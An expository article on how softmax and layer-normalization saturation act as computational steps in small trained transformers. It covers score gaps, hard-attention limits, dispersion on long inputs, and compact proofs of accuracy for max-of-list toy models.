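# Softmax and layer-normalization saturation as computational steps in small trained transformers

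## Softmax, layer normalization and the linear picture of a transformer

Softmax and layer normalization are operations inside the transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to one, and a transformer uses it to set how much each earlier word contributes to the processing of the current one. Layer normalization rescales a vector to a standard size, which helps training. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who reverse-engineer trained networks, often set both operations aside to study the rest of the network, and much circuit analysis starts from this simplified account. But in small networks trained on tasks like finding the largest number in a list or adding two numbers, both operations can do part of the computation.

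### One token through one layer

One example is a one-layer transformer trained to output the largest digit in a short list. Given the input "3 8 5 =", it should output "8". Each of the four input symbols is a token, the unit of text that a transformer processes. The transformer architecture comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). The formulas below mostly follow the cleaner definitions in *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of recipes for writing algorithms into a transformer's weights by hand.

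The network first replaces each token with a vector, its embedding, and adds a second vector for the token's position. This sum is the starting value of the position's residual stream, a running vector to which every later part of the network adds its output. For the equals sign, at position 4, the starting value is $x_4$. Each position has its own stream, and only attention carries information from one to another.

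An attention head does the carrying. It multiplies the stream at the current position $i$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and the stream at each position $j$ by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key. The attention score is their dot product, divided by a constant:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. In a language model a mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so a token draws only on itself and on what came before it. Softmax then converts the scores into attention weights:

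$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Suppose the head, at the equals sign, assigns scores of 0.5, 2.5 and 1.5 to the tokens 3, 8 and 5, and 0 to the equals sign itself. The exponentials are about 1.65, 12.18, 4.48 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.09, 0.63, 0.23 and 0.05. The head multiplies each stream by a third matrix, $W_V$, to get a value vector, averages the value vectors with these weights, and uses a fourth matrix, $W_O$, to map the result back into the stream:

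$$h_i = W_O \sum_j \alpha_{ij} W_V x_j$$

So the equals sign receives a vector that is 63 percent "8" and 37 percent a mix of the wrong tokens. That mix interferes with this task, and larger gaps between the scores would shrink it.

If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. In the original transformer's 64-dimensional heads, a typical unscaled score would therefore be around 8 in size. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores this large push the softmax into regions where its gradient, the signal by which training adjusts the weights, is extremely small, so they divided the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$. They treated extreme attention as a hazard of training, but the architecture still allows it, because the weights in $W_Q$ and $W_K$ can grow until the scores are as large as is useful for the task.

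Next comes the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer), which works on each position separately. It applies a matrix, sets negative results to zero, and applies a second matrix:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\max(0,\; W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

The cut at zero is an activation function called ReLU; many models use smoother versions. The MLP's output also joins the residual stream. Last, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final stream into output logits, one number for every token in the vocabulary, and the token with the highest logit is the prediction. (Some papers call attention scores logits as well. Here an attention score is always the number that goes into a head's softmax, and an output logit the number that comes out at the end.)

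### The normalization formulas, and where they sit

The walk-through left out normalization, as most walk-throughs do. For a vector $x$ with $d$ components, layer normalization subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the components and divides by their standard deviation. A learned gain $\gamma$ and bias $\beta$, one of each per component, follow:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i-\mu)^2$$

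Here $\odot$ means component-by-component multiplication, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant, typically about $10^{-5}$, that prevents division by zero. The denominator, called the normalization scale, depends on the input, so every token has its own scale at every layer.

Layer normalization with a gain of 1 and no bias maps the vector (3, 1, −1, −3), which has mean 0 and variance 5, to roughly (1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34). Doubling the input to (6, 2, −2, −6) or adding 1 to every component leaves that output unchanged.

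Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, guessed that only the first of these two invariances matters for training, and dropped the mean:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i} x_i^2}}$$

Layer normalization and RMSNorm give the same result on a vector whose mean is zero. On the shifted vector (4, 2, 0, −2), layer normalization gives the same result as before, while RMSNorm gives about (1.63, 0.82, 0, −0.82). Zhang and Sennrich found that RMSNorm performed comparably to layer normalization on translation and other tasks, with 7 to 64 percent less running time. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), RMSNorm has since become the usual choice in large models, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

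Transformers also differ in where they apply layer normalization. If $f$ is an attention layer or an MLP, the 2017 transformer computed $\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x + f(x))$, now called post-norm. The current standard, pre-norm, computes $x + f(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x))$ and adds a final normalization just before the unembedding. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes a newer variant, Peri-LN, which normalizes both the input and the output of $f$.

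The choice between post-norm and pre-norm matters for interpreting a network. Post-norm rescales the residual stream at every step, so the stream is no longer a plain sum of the layers' outputs. In pre-norm, the stream remains a plain sum because each layer normalizes a copy of it, computes on that copy, and adds the result to the unnormalized original.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

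The Anthropic paper *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) built on that sum. It is the origin of the picture used in much of the later work on circuits, although Elhage and colleagues note that many of the underlying observations are older.

They began by regrouping the four matrices of a head into two. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only ever act together, as the product $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, and this product fixes the attention scores. It is the core of the QK circuit, the part of the head that determines where it attends. $W_V$ and $W_O$ likewise act only as $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, the core of the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from the places it attends to. The head's output becomes

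$$h_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

If the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are constants, this is a linear map, so adding two sets of input streams adds their outputs, and doubling the inputs doubles the output. The weights are not constants, however, because they come from a softmax over scores that depend on the same streams. Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model once to record every attention pattern, then running it again with those patterns fixed. In the second run of an attention-only model, the output logits are a linear function of the tokens.

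One can then multiply everything out. For a one-layer model without MLP or normalization, with $t_j$ the vector that has a 1 in the slot of token $j$ and zeros elsewhere, and leaving positions aside,

$$\mathrm{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i \;+\; \sum_{h}\sum_{j} \alpha^{h}_{ij}\; W_U W^{h}_{OV} W_E\, t_j$$

where $W_E$ holds the token embeddings and $h$ runs over the heads. Each term is a path from a token to the output, and each product of matrices is a lookup table with one row and one column per vocabulary item. With a vocabulary of around 50,000 tokens such a table has some 2.5 billion entries. For a toy vocabulary of ten digits and an equals sign it has 121.

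In the tables for one small language model, 10 of the 12 heads appeared to copy, meaning that attending to a token raised the probability of that same token coming next. The tables also exposed mistakes that result from how the two circuits multiply. A head that raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay", and Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights.

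### What the picture holds fixed

Most of the paper concerns models with no MLPs, which they call "a very dramatic simplification", and they name their lack of progress on MLPs as a major weakness. They list the omission of layer normalization among the changes they "consider to be more superficial" and mention it in one sentence: "We also ignore layer normalization."

Elhage and colleagues left layer normalization out of their equations but not out of their models, and they justify the omission in an appendix. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, so it can be folded into the neighbouring weight matrices. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) uses the same fact to replace layer normalization with the cheaper RMSNorm, without changing what the network computes, wherever a linear layer comes directly before it. The gain and bias can also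 be folded in. The remaining step divides the vector by a number, which doesn't change its direction. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat the division as "a variable reweighting of the set of path terms", in which all paths through a given normalization grow or shrink together. The algebra is correct, but it leaves out how the reweighting factor is computed, and that factor is a nonlinear function of everything in the stream.

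This convention is still in use. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) writes the residual stream as a sum of component outputs "with normalization absorbed". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the same additive form but calls it schematic, because real blocks also contain layer normalization and softmaxes.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) included MLPs in the linear picture by training a second network to imitate a language model's MLPs. This network is made of units called features, of which only a few are active at a time and many correspond to concepts a person can name. For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues froze the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their values from the original run. This leaves a graph in which features feed one another through linear paths, and the only nonlinearity is the threshold at which each feature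 switches on. After a correction for the imitation's errors, the graph reproduces the model's output on that prompt exactly. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but may be inaccurate elsewhere.

An account of this kind is a *linear circuit description*. It presents a model as sums of linear paths between features, with MLP features as the only nonlinear parts. It holds fixed the softmax that produces the attention pattern and the division that normalization performs. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later analyzed part of how the attention pattern is computed. They split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the query position and one at the key position. They acknowledge that this does not directly explain how positions compete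 inside the softmax.

Softmax and layer normalization can both saturate, and the small models discussed below make use of this. A softmax is saturated when the gaps between its scores are so large that the attention weights barely change when the scores do. Layer normalization is saturated when one component of the vector accounts for nearly all of the quantity it divides by. If that component grows further, the divisor grows with it, and the output hardly changes.

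Saturation can also make gradient-based attribution inaccurate. Elhage and colleagues point out that when a head attends confidently to one position, its softmax is saturated, so the gradient on the key is small. Gradient-based attribution will then assign little importance to the token at that position, even when that token is the reason the head attended there.

### Why study this in toy models

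In a large language model, it is hard to tell whether a saturated softmax performs a computation or merely accompanies it, because thousands of other components could be contributing. A toy model, meaning a network of tens to some thousands of parameters trained on one algorithmic task, has fewer such components, and a person can print out every weight. (Elhage and colleagues use "toy" more loosely, for attention-only language models that are far larger.) The right answer to any input is also known, which *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) gives as a reason for working on arithmetic. That paper trained 46 small transformers, many to better than 99.999 percent accuracy.

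It is often possible to test a model on every input. A model that takes four digits, for example, has 10,000 possible inputs. This soon becomes infeasible as the inputs get longer. Ten-digit addition has about $10^{20}$ pairs of numbers, so the evidence has to come from samples, deliberately difficult cases and reasoning about the weights.

*AlgZoo* is the clearest example of how far reasoning about the weights can go. It is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, released in January 2026. It includes transformers, but the networks ARC analysed in most detail are recurrent, which means they take in a sequence one number at a time. The smallest of these has 10 parameters and picks out the second-largest of two numbers. From the signs of the weights and a few comparisons between them, ARC's researchers derived an error rate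 of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the one they measured. They more or less understand a 32-parameter version for three numbers. They do not yet understand a 432-parameter version for ten numbers, even though it is small enough to inspect.

The same networks show why it matters where a set of weights came from. Once ARC's researchers understood the 10-parameter model, they could write down weights, all plus or minus 1, that solve the task perfectly. Training had found a similar solution that performed slightly worse. The gap was wider for three numbers, where the trained network reached 98.5 percent accuracy and the hand-built one reached 99.99 percent. A proof that suitable weights exist, weights written by hand, and weights found by training are different kinds of evidence, and only the last bears on what trained transformers do.

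## How a softmax becomes a near-hard selector

The head that selects the largest digit in "3 8 5 =" put 63 percent of its attention on the "8". Multiplying its four attention scores by five raises that to 99.3 percent. The scores keep their ranking, but the gaps between them grow. Training can do this by scaling $W_Q$ and $W_K$ by about 2.24 each, because each matrix appears once as a factor in every attention score. The result is near-hard selection, in which the head puts almost all its attention on one position or spreads it evenly over a tied set.

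### How large a gap is large enough

Softmax responds only to differences between scores. Suppose the highest of $n$ scores is $s^*$ and the other $n-1$ all trail it by the same score gap $\Delta$. The winner's weight is then

$$p = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + (n-1)\,e^{s^*-\Delta}} = \frac{1}{1+(n-1)\,e^{-\Delta}}$$

The formula gives the smallest weight the top score can receive for a given gap, because rivals that trail by more receive less weight. In the digit example, the gap is 1 (2.5 against 1.5) and the formula gives 0.48. The actual weight is 0.63 because two of the three rivals trail by more than 1.

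| Positions $n$ | Winner's weight at gap 2 | at gap 5 | at gap 10 | Gap needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.451 | 0.943 | 0.9996 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 0.069 | 0.600 | 0.996 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.129 | 0.957 | 11.5 |

With a gap of 5, the top position gets about 94% of the weight when there are ten positions, but only about 13% when there are a thousand. Each other position gets only 1/148 of the top position's weight, but 999 of them together get almost seven times as much as the top position. The gap needed to give the top position weight $p$ is $\Delta = \ln\frac{(n-1)\,p}{1-p}$, so each tenfold increase in the number of positions raises the required gap by about 2.3.

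The table also shows saturation. With ten positions, widening the gap from 10 to 12 raises the winner's weight from 0.9996 to 0.9999, which will hardly affect the rest of the network.

In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) write transformers by hand with perfectly hard attention, then work out how much larger the weights have to be to convert them to softmax. Multiplying $W_Q$ and $W_K$ by a constant $c$ multiplies every gap between scores by $c^2$. The queries and keys in their networks contain only −1, 0 and 1, so unequal scores differ by at least $1/\sqrt{d_k}$. For vectors of length 64 that is 1/8, and a $c$ of about 9 raises it to 10. In some earlier hand-built networks, the gaps shrink as the input gets longer, and according to Brösamle and Eckstein, the weights would have to grow polynomially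 with the input length to compensate.

### Ties, and two kinds of hard attention

If $k$ positions share the highest score and the rest trail by $\Delta$, each of the $k$ gets

$$\frac{1}{k+(n-k)\,e^{-\Delta}}$$

which approaches $1/k$ as the gap grows. Given "8 3 8 =", the digit head would split its attention between the two eights. That does no harm, because the average of two copies of "8" is still "8" (leaving positions aside). If the tied tokens differ, the head outputs a mixture, and larger weights will not help, since a difference of zero stays zero under any scaling. A near-tie is another matter. Two scores that differ by 0.1 split the attention 52.5 to 47.5, but after a hundredfold scaling they differ by 10 and the first takes essentially everything.

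Theorists work with two idealized versions of this limit. *Average-hard attention* divides the weight evenly over the set $M$ of positions with the highest score:

$$\alpha_j = \begin{cases} 1/|M| & \text{if } j \in M \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

*Unique-hard attention* always picks one position, breaking ties by a rule such as "take the leftmost". *Average-hard attention* splits the weight equally among the positions tied for the top score. Brösamle and Eckstein use only average-hard attention because it is the one a softmax approaches as its scores grow. They also show that the absolute differences between softmax and average-hard weights, summed over all $n$ positions, are at most $2n\,e^{-\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the distance from the top score to the next lower one. For ten positions and a distance of 10, the bound is 0.0009. The actual sum is 0.0008 if one position has the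 top score and the other nine are tied below it.

The choice between average-hard and unique-hard attention affects what a head can compute. In *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) describe two operations available to average-hard attention, which they call saturated attention. A head can retrieve the position that best matches a query, or it can give all positions the same score and output the mean of their values. The mean lets a network count, and unique-hard attention cannot produce it directly.

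A tie can also serve as a signal. In *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers*, Saha, Ye and colleagues (2026) construct a head that detects whether any item in a list passes a test. An item that passes gets a score of 0, and one that fails gets −1 or less. All items carry the value 1. The list is supplemented by a *fallback token*, a position that takes the attention when nothing else matches, which always has a score of 0 and carries the value 2. If no item passes, the fallback token gets all the attention and the head outputs 2. If one item passes, the output drops to 1.5, and further passes lower it more. With two, for example, three positions tie and the output is $(2+1+1)/3$, about 1.33. A later layer can therefore detect whether any item passed. Because the scores are whole numbers, the gap below the tied set is at least 1, and a scaling factor that grows with the logarithm of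 the problem size is enough to make the construction work with softmax.

These are all weights that someone chose. Whether gradient descent would choose anything similar depends on how it changes the gap.

### Why training widens the gap

Let $g_j$ be the slope of the loss in the direction of the vector that the head copies from position $j$. A lower slope means a more helpful token. Differentiating through the softmax gives

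$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = \alpha_j\,(g_j - \bar g), \qquad \bar g = \sum_k \alpha_k\, g_k$$

Gradient descent therefore raises the score of every token that is more helpful than the current attention-weighted average, and lowers the others. Suppose the winner is the most helpful token, with slope $g^*$, and its rivals all have the slope $g$. The formula then reduces to

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s^*} = -\,p(1-p)\,(g-g^*)$$

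The gradient's sign stays the same for as long as the winner is the better token to copy, so the gap keeps growing. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the winner has half the attention, but with ten positions it falls to 0.054 at a gap of 5 and 0.0004 at a gap of 10. If gradient descent acted on the scores directly and the slopes stayed constant, reaching a gap of 10 would take roughly a hundred times as long as reaching 5. This vanishing gradient, which Vaswani and colleagues suspected when they scaled down their scores, slows the approach to hard selection but does not reverse it.

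Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, proved where the process leads in a stripped-down model. The model has a single head with one trainable query vector $q$ and a fixed output layer, and its loss falls strictly as the output moves toward the correct label. In each training input, one token is the best to copy. Tarzanagh and colleagues consider the shortest query that puts this token ahead by a gap of at least 1 everywhere:

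$$\min_q \|q\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad q\cdot(k_{\text{best}} - k_t) \ge 1 \;\text{ for every other token } t \text{ of every input}$$

This is the optimization problem of a support vector machine, a classical method that separates two groups of points by the widest possible margin. Here the margin is a score gap. The solution points in the direction that makes the smallest gap grow fastest as the query vector gets longer.

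One of the paper's examples has three input tokens. The best token's key is (−0.1, 1), and the other two keys are (0, 0) and (1, 0). The max-margin query points along (−0.1, 1). When the query has length 10, the best token's score is about 10 and 11 higher than the other two, and it gets 99.99 percent of the attention. Gradient descent from various starting points turned the query toward this direction while its length kept growing.

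If every input has one strictly best token, the best query of length at most $R$ approaches the max-margin direction as $R$ grows, but this doesn't show that training finds that query. For gradient descent, Tarzanagh and colleagues proved that the query grows without limit when all the other tokens in an input are equally unhelpful. If there is also only one training input, the query's direction converges to the max-margin direction. For several inputs and arbitrary tokens, their guarantee is local, covering queries that start long enough and close enough to a suitable direction. Such a query grows without limit along that direction. A direction can qualify if the token it selects is better than its closest competitors, even when a better token exists elsewhere in the input. Gradient descent can therefore also make a head attend almost entirely to a token that is not the best one.

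In the synthetic experiments, the winner's average weight climbed to 1. Plain gradient descent slowed down as the gradients vanished, and a variant that rescales every step to a fixed size reached 1 faster. In an image transformer trained for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, attention concentrated on fewer and fewer image patches as the last layer's query-key weights grew. This trend agrees with the theory, although a model with a dozen layers and many heads is far outside the theorems' scope.

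Merrill and colleagues had documented the growth three years earlier. In 104 saved checkpoints of T5-base, a Google language model with 220 million parameters, they found that the length of the parameter vector grew in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps, while its direction settled. They proved that if all parameters grow at the same rate, a network converges to its saturated version, which is the limit as all its weights are multiplied by an ever larger constant.

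To measure how close real models were to saturation, Merrill and colleagues multiplied the weights by 1,000 and compared the hidden vectors before and after. A cosine similarity of 1 means that the direction did not change. The language models T5 and XLNet reached at least 0.9 in their last layer, and RoBERTa reached 0.65 (but 0.94 one layer earlier). Untrained versions were near zero, except for T5. The 38-million-parameter language models that they trained themselves reached 1.00. In those trained on newspaper text, the attention heads fell mainly into two groups, with some attending to about one position and others to about 41, the average number available.

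This measure covers the whole network, so it is only indirect evidence about the softmax. The count of positions comes from the models *after* scaling, when near-hard attention is almost guaranteed, so it shows which positions a head attends to most but not how sharply it attended to them before scaling. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, could in principle limit the growth, but in preliminary experiments it did so only at unusually high settings.

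More direct measurements suggest that most heads in larger models stay well short of saturation. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) fed about 4,000 tokens of program code to Google's Gemma models and measured the spread of each head's scores (the highest minus the lowest). The average was 5.7 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.8 in the 7-billion one. No gap can exceed the spread, so a head with a spread of 5.7 can put at most 7 percent of its attention on any one of 4,000 tokens. The widest spreads, 14.8 and 32.7, are wide enough for near-hard selection. Veličković and colleagues suggest that spreads may stay modest because noise in the training labels keeps weights from growing indefinitely, or because of the same vanishing gradient. Layer normalization adds another constraint. It fixes the size of the vectors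 that enter the dot product, so a head can raise its scores only through $W_Q$ and $W_K$.

Toy tasks are more favourable to hard selection because they have few positions, no label noise, and often one token that is always the right one to copy. The max-finding models discussed in the next section were trained on tasks of this kind.

### When rounding makes the selection exact

In exact arithmetic, a softmax gives every score a positive weight, but on a computer, the weight of a score far enough below the highest one rounds to zero.

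Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, give a lemma for exact selection in binary32, the usual 32-bit number format. If one position's score exceeds every other score by at least 256, the head outputs that position's value vector bit for bit. They needed this for a hand-built transformer that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

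The smallest positive number in binary32 is $2^{-149}$, and anything below half of it rounds to zero. Since $e^{-104}$ is below $2^{-150}$, a gap of 104 between the top score and the others would be enough to make their exponentials round to zero. Zhou and Lu chose 256 because it is a power of two. The number of lower scores doesn't matter, because their exponentials add nothing to the softmax sum.

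The result is conditional on how the kernel, the low-level routine that computes attention, does its arithmetic. The kernel must

- find the highest score first and subtract it from all the others, rounding the results to binary32;
- use an exponential function that returns exactly 1 at 0, and exactly 0 at −256 and below;
- add up the weighted values and the exponentials separately in binary32, and divide only after both sums are complete;
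- round the quotient once, to a format that contains 0 and 1 exactly.

The format must also represent the winner's value vector exactly, which is easy for zeros and ones but not for arbitrary numbers. The conditions exclude kernels that squash large scores, put a floor under the exponential or add a small constant to the denominator. Subtracting the maximum is standard practice, in PyTorch for example, but Zhou and Lu do not claim that production kernels, including the fused kernels that compute attention in blocks, meet the other conditions. They also show nothing about learning. The largest spread measured in Gemma, 32.7, would leave a rival with about $6\times10^{-15}$ of the winner's weight, which is far too large for this format to round to zero.

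The winner's computed weight becomes exactly 1 at a much smaller gap than the one at which the rivals' weights become 0. With ten positions and a gap of 19, the rivals' exponentials are together too small to change the sum when added to 1 in binary32. The winner's weight is then exactly 1, although each rival's weight is still slightly above 0. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, any weight above about 0.998 rounds to 1, so a gap of 8.5 is enough with ten positions. A small trained model can therefore output an attention weight of 1.0 without its softmax being a hard selector in Zhou and Lu's sense.

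Rounding does not help in the same way when positions tie. A computer can store the weights exactly when two positions tie and each gets 1/2, but not when three tie and each gets 1/3. Brösamle and Eckstein note that a larger gap does not reduce this error. Their solution relies on the residual stream containing only −1, 0 and 1. After each attention layer, they insert an MLP that rounds any entry within a quarter of one of these values to that value.

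### Longer inputs spread the attention

A gap that suffices for ten positions may fail for a thousand, and Veličković and colleagues proved that for ordinary softmax attention this failure is unavoidable. If all scores lie within a fixed spread $\delta$, then each of the $n$ weights satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n}\,e^{-\delta} \;\le\; \alpha_j \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\,e^{\delta}$$

The upper bound on each weight follows from giving one position the highest possible score and comparing it with $n$ copies of the lowest. As $n$ grows, every weight shrinks toward zero in proportion to $1/n$, an effect called dispersion.

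The spread of a transformer's scores has a fixed limit. A finite vocabulary gives finitely many input vectors, so they fit inside a bounded region. An attention layer outputs weighted averages, which stay within the region that contains the averaged vectors. An MLP is a continuous function, so it maps a closed bounded region to another one. The vectors may be large by the last layer, but the limit on their size is the same for ten input tokens as for ten million, so the limit on the scores is too. This argument assumes continuous layers and attention over all positions.

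The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic. A head with a gap above 104, run on Zhou and Lu's kernel, would keep selecting one position at any length. For smaller gaps the theorem holds, but the length at which it starts to matter grows rapidly with the gap. The selected position's share of attention falls to half when there are 148 other positions at a gap of 5, and 22,000 at a gap of 10.

To see the effect in a trained network, Veličković and colleagues trained a model with a single attention head between two MLPs to report a feature of the largest item in a set. They trained it on sets of up to 16 items, then tested it on larger sets with values from the same distribution. The head attended sharply to the largest item in sets of 16, but its attention flattened and accuracy fell on larger sets, as these averages over ten training runs show.

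| Items in the set | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 98.6% | 94.3% | 81.3% | 53.8% | 22.6% | 12.4% |
| Adaptive temperature | 98.6% | 94.5% | 82.1% | 57.7% | 24.9% | 14.0% |

The second row shows their proposed remedy, which is to divide all scores by a temperature $\theta$ before the softmax. A $\theta$ below 1 widens every gap between scores. Veličković and colleagues compute $\theta$ separately for each input from the entropy of the attention weights, which measures how spread out the weights are. They fitted the formula on inputs where the largest item had *not* received the highest score, and they never let $\theta$ exceed 1. The method requires no retraining. The gain is statistically significant on sets of 64 items or more but never exceeds four percentage points.

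Dispersion is probably only one cause of the decline. The largest items in a set of 16,384 values are typically much closer together than those in a set of 16, so the gap between the top two scores shrinks as the number of competing items grows. The head also makes more ranking mistakes. For this reason, Veličković and colleagues advise against setting the temperature to zero, which would turn softmax into hard attention. When the wrong item has the highest score, hard attention puts all its weight on that item, while a softer head still gives some weight to the right one.

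They then tried the method in Gemma 2B on CLRS-Text, a benchmark of thirty classical algorithms written out as text. Adjusting the temperature only at test time did not work, partly because a number often spans several tokens, so the right attention pattern is not a single spike. When they also fine-tuned the model with the adaptive temperature, it beat the ordinary version on nearly all the algorithms. They describe the technique as ad hoc and stress that their theorem still applies to it.

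*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2026) replaces the softmax with α-entmax, which can assign irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero, so their weights no longer add up as the input gets longer.

Theoretical work often takes another route and multiplies the scores by the logarithm of the input length. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, build this factor into their definition of a transformer, because without it softmax attention cannot stay focused on a few positions at every length. A rival that trails by $\Delta$ now gets $e^{-\Delta\ln n} = n^{-\Delta}$ times the winner's weight, and the winner's share becomes

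$$p = \frac{1}{1+(n-1)\,n^{-\Delta}}$$

With 1,000 positions and a gap of 2, the factor raises the top-scoring position's share of the attention from less than 1 percent to 99.9 percent. As the input gets longer, the weight on that position with the factor applied tends to 1 if the gap is greater than 1 and to 0 if it is less than 1.

The $\ln n$ factor lets scores grow with input length, so the assumption of a fixed spread no longer holds. Standard transformers don't have this factor, so a proof that relies on it is weak evidence of how a standard model will behave on inputs longer than those it was trained on. If a toy model's inputs all have the same length, $\ln n$ is a constant, about 2.3 for ten positions, and the difference disappears because training can absorb it into $W_Q$.

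## Toy models that compute by selecting: maximum, sorting and presence tests

Gradient descent finds heads much like the invented one that picked the "8" out of "3 8 5 =". Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers. Each model has one layer with one attention head, a residual stream of length 32, and no MLP or normalization. The numbers run from 0 to 63, each with its own token, and the prediction comes from the last position. The models were trained on 384,000 random lists, about 2 percent of the 16.8 million possible. Their average accuracy across all possible lists is 99.92 percent.

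### The largest of four numbers

The attention scores of such a model form a table with a row for each possible final token and a column for each token it could attend to. The rows are nearly identical, and in each one the score rises with the value of the attended token. The score grows by 1.236 on average when the value grows by 1, so a token gets $e^{1.236} \approx 3.44$ times the attention of a token one smaller. Token order hardly matters, since accuracy changed by at most 0.01 points when Gross and colleagues deleted the part of the scores that depends on position.

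The OV circuit copies the attended token by raising its output logit above all others, except for tokens below about 7. This exception rarely matters, because all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01 percent of lists.

Whether the head reaches near-hard selection depends on the list. By the score-gap formula, the largest of four numbers is guaranteed at least 99 percent of the attention once the score gap is 5.7, which here requires a lead of 5 over the runner-up. One random list in sixteen contains a number one below the maximum. The maximum then gets 78 percent of the attention if there is one such number and the others are far smaller, and 53 percent if there are three. The model can still answer correctly because the maximum only needs the highest output logit, but the margin is small. With the same slope, the four eights in a list like 9 8 8 8 8 would together get more attention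 than the nine.

Thaker's *Mechanistic Interpretability of Transformers* reports that a similar one-head model levelled off at about 96 percent accuracy on unseen pairs. Even with only two numbers in each list, most of its mistakes were on neighbouring values such as 53 and 54, and in one failed example the attention was split across both numbers. Thaker suspects that the training data had too few close pairs. A version trained on lists of up to ten numbers, where close numbers appear together more often, reached 99.92 percent.

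Models can reach perfect accuracy when they have fewer values to tell apart. Bau Lab's *Max of List* (2026), a puzzle from an interpretability group at Northeastern University, includes a one-layer attention-only model that finds the largest digit in a list with 100 percent accuracy. A two-layer model in the same puzzle does the same for numbers up to 99, each split into two digit tokens.

### What imperfect selection costs a proof

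Gross and colleagues wanted to prove a lower bound on each model's accuracy without running it on every list. This would be easy if the head attended only to the largest number. Apart from small effects of position, the output would then depend only on that number and the final token, whose residual stream also feeds into the output, and there are only 2,080 such combinations. Most of the mathematics in the paper is needed because the head also gives some attention to the other numbers.

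A proof of the model's accuracy has to account for how softmax distributes that leftover attention. If the proof allowed all the head's attention to fall on the worst number and none on the maximum, the provable accuracy would be zero. But softmax weights depend on the tokens, so a number that would cause a large error per unit of attention may attract little attention, while a less harmful number attracts more.

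The central lemma deals with this trade-off. If two positions in a list hold different numbers, both smaller than the maximum, then setting both positions to the first number or both to the second gives two new lists, and at least one of them is at least as bad for the model as the original. Repeating this step leaves lists with at most three different numbers, namely the maximum, the final token and one other. If the model is correct on the relevant lists of this kind, it is also correct on the original. The number of cases to check now grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, whereas the number for brute force is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the list's length.

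A still shorter, "sub-cubic" proof groups all numbers that are below the maximum by at least some chosen distance. It separately assumes the worst case for their attention and for their effect. If any non-maximum number is closer than that distance, the proof counts the list as an error, whatever the model does on it. A required distance of 5 would count 23 percent of all four-number lists as errors, so near-ties probably explain much of the accuracy that this proof fails to certify.

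| Numbers in the list | Actual accuracy | Cubic bound | Sub-cubic bound | Operations, brute force | Operations, cubic proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.9% | 95.3% | 70.2% | $2^{47}$ | $2^{25}$ |
| 5 | 99.9% | 94.1% | 70.5% | $2^{54}$ | $2^{26}$ |
| 10 | 99.9% | 91.4% | 67.4% | $2^{86}$ | $2^{28}$ |
| 20 | 99.5% | 88.4% | 56.1% | $2^{148}$ | $2^{29}$ |

Each row averages 151 models, and the accuracies for five or more numbers are estimated from samples. For four numbers, the cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and its accuracy bound is less than five percentage points lower. Some proofs save more computation by replacing the table of scores with a single ascending list used for every final token. In one family of these proofs, the bounds tended to be tighter for models whose tables were close to that form.

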